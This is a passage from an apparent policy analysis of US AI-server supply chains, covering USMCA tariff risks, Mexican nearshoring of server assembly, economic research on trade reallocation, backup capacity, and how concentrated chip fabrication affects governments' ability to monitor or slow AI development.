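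If USMCA duty-free treatment ended, no factory would have to stop operating, and most server importers would probably pay nothing extra under the tariffs in force in December 2026. They could pay more if a new tariff exempted only USMCA goods. According to the Dallas Fed, more trade depended on USMCA in early 2026 than a year earlier, and computers and related equipment accounted for much of the increase.

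If a large tariff did apply, companies would probably move final assembly to Texas. Wistron began mass production in Fort Worth 15 months after Nvidia's announcement. Buyers would pay more in the meantime, but would still get their servers. Resilience would suffer lasting damage if Mexican plants then closed, because the United States would have one fewer place to get servers.

### What economists have found

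Research on earlier tariffs helps show whether moving production changes what a country depends on. Alfaro and Chor (2025), in *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade*, studied US imports from 2017 to 2025 and found that the United States had decoupled from China but not from the rest of the world. China's share of US imports fell from about 21% to 9% over the period, across more than 5,300 product categories, according to NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (2026). Mexico and Vietnam each gained more than three percentage points. Countries outside the top 20 suppliers gained almost nothing, so US buyers mostly relied more on countries that already supplied them.

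Alfaro and Chor also found that products with custom parts and close supplier relationships moved later, mostly after 2021, once companies saw that the tariffs would last. Taiwan's gains came overwhelmingly from computers and semiconductors, so for AI hardware, leaving China has meant relying more on Taiwan. About 71% of the tariffs showed up in import prices. At that rate, a 25% tariff would add about US$530,000 to the price of a US$3 million rack, though buyers who urgently need servers might pay a larger share of the tariff.

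Import shares record only the last country a product came from. In an earlier paper, *Global Supply Chains*, Alfaro and Chor doubted whether the shift would reduce US dependence on supply chains linked to China, and noted that imports from Mexico and Vietnam were already getting more expensive.

Utar, Cebreros Zurita and Torres (2025), in *The US-China Trade War and the Relocation of Global Value Chains*, used confidential customs records for every Mexican exporter from 2015 to 2021. They scored each company by the share of its 2017 exports that competed with Chinese goods later subject to US tariffs, weighted by the size of the tariff. A company with half its exports in products where the US tariff on Chinese goods rose by 25 percentage points would score 0.125. The study compared companies with high and low scores before and after the tariffs.

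The two groups had followed similar paths before 2018. Afterward, among companies in Mexico's IMMEX export program, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the score raised exports to the United States by 37%. Companies outside the program saw little effect. Exports by foreign multinationals grew 2.5 times as much as those of Mexican-owned companies in the program.

In the study's data, multinationals from outside the United States bought more inputs from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam, but not from China. Mexican subsidiaries of US companies bought more from both the United States and China. The data end before the AI server boom, so they don't measure how large the effect on servers was. Taiwanese server makers later followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale, moving factories out of China while many of their suppliers stayed in Asia.

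*Mexico in U.S. Supply Chains*, a Federal Reserve staff study by Aristizabal-Ramirez, Avalos and colleagues (2026), reaches a compatible result with different data. It compares Mexico's exports in 2014–2017 with those in 2021–2024 and attributes 53% of the increase to US tariffs on China, 35% to growth already under way and 12% to other causes. About 14 percentage points of the tariff effect seem to involve Chinese production or processing in Mexico. Simple transshipment, where Chinese goods pass through almost unchanged, accounts for less than one point.

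That is good evidence against the claim that Mexico mainly relabels Chinese goods. It is weaker evidence about servers, because the study tests only for goods from China. A Taiwanese tray that workers in Juárez install in a rack would not count as Chinese transshipment, however little value the Mexican plant added. Aristizabal-Ramirez and colleagues also had no data on who owns the factories, so they treat their estimates as rough bounds.

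The most skeptical evidence comes from a 2025 OECD review, *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions*. It uses a model of the world economy to compare today's trade with a scenario in which every country raises tariffs, subsidizes domestic production and restricts foreign sourcing. In that scenario, global trade falls by more than 18% and output by more than 5%. Canada is among the economies that lose over 10%, according to Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*. When the OECD applied the same supply shocks to both scenarios, more than half of the economies had less stable output in the localized one.

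A country that buys only from itself has no other suppliers when something goes wrong at home. In the OECD's model, shocks in other domestic industries usually do more damage than foreign shocks. This result does not apply easily to server assembly in Mexico, where companies have added a location while keeping their Asian suppliers. The OECD also warns that the model's broad sectors may hide problems in critical products such as semiconductors. Buyers in the model can substitute one input for another, but a leading GPU has almost no substitutes.

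A country can benefit from trade diversion without making its customers' supply any safer. In *Mexico gains from U.S.-China trade war; inefficiencies limit benefit*, Reyes-Heroles, Torres and Morales-Burnett use another model to estimate that the US-China tariffs raised Mexican output by 0.35% in the medium run and 1.08% once companies had time to invest. Canada gained very little because its industries are less like China's.

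### How much is Mexico worth as a backup?

The best argument for nearshoring is that it has already removed a large risk. China supplied 60.4% of US computer equipment imports in 2017 and 2% in the first half of 2026. The Chinese government can no longer cut off more than half of those imports by stopping assembly plants there from supplying American customers. The Dallas Fed calls Taiwanese investment in Mexico and Texas an initial success in bringing a critical supply chain back to North America.

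Moving server assembly from China to Taiwan and Mexico protects US buyers from a Chinese ban on server exports, but a military crisis over Taiwan could still cut off the accelerators that go into the servers. The two dangers are connected because China is also the government most likely to blockade Taiwan, and a trade conflict bad enough to stop exports might come with a threat to the island.

Supporters can also point out that small disruptions are much more common than wars. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of a tariff, strike or outage that stops assembly for four weeks, and a 1% chance of a blockade that stops everything for a year. The expected loss is 0.8 weeks a year from the small disruptions and about 0.5 weeks from the blockade. With these made-up numbers, a backup that covers only assembly prevents most of the average loss. If the chance of a blockade were 3%, the blockade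 would account for most of the loss instead. Averages also understate the case for preparing for a blockade, because losing a whole year of new hardware at once is much harder to manage than losing a few days every year.

The opposing view is that Mexico has taken over the easiest step while the difficult ones have not moved. Banamex, whose figures put Mexico ahead of Taiwan in the second quarter, similarly describes the boom as a deepening of Mexico's manufacturing integration "rather than a displacement of Taiwanese industrial leadership", Mexico News Daily reports. The move has also added risks from a land border, a strained power grid and an unsettled trade pact.

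This criticism is right about a blockade but too strong in general. Buyers still receive some servers directly from Taiwan, so a problem in Juárez delays only part of their supply. If accelerators packaged in Arizona become available, a region with experienced server plants could use them immediately instead of having to ship them to Asia for assembly.

Spare capacity would do more for resilience than another factory running at full capacity. If Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a third of US server imports and neither has spare capacity, losing either would cut those imports by about a third. If the other could raise output by 20% in an emergency, it would make up about seven percentage points of that loss, provided the parts were available. Idle assembly lines are cheap compared with idle accelerators, but a contract manufacturer earns nothing from idle lines unless its customers pay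 to keep them ready.

### What concentration means for control over AI

Concentrated production makes it easier for a government to monitor AI development or slow it down. Nearly every leading accelerator passes through a few fabrication and packaging plants, most of them TSMC's, so officials can check designs and customers there before the chips spread to thousands of data centers. US export controls already use this. Their due-diligence rule for chip factories and packaging companies, for example, would be much harder to enforce with hundreds of manufacturers.

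Nearshoring spreads out assembly but hardly changes where chips are fabricated. New fabs and packaging plants in Arizona would have a larger effect, because they would give US authorities direct access to part of the production without another government's cooperation. If several other countries also built leading-edge fabs, supply would be more resilient, but an agreement to limit production would need all of them to take part. Five equal producers would bring the HHI for fabrication down to 2,000, and any one of them could undermine a limit by expanding production.

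Controlling production is also a slow way to limit AI. It reduces the number of new accelerators, but those already installed can keep training and running models for years. A government that wanted a quick slowdown would have to act on data centers directly, wherever their servers were assembled.
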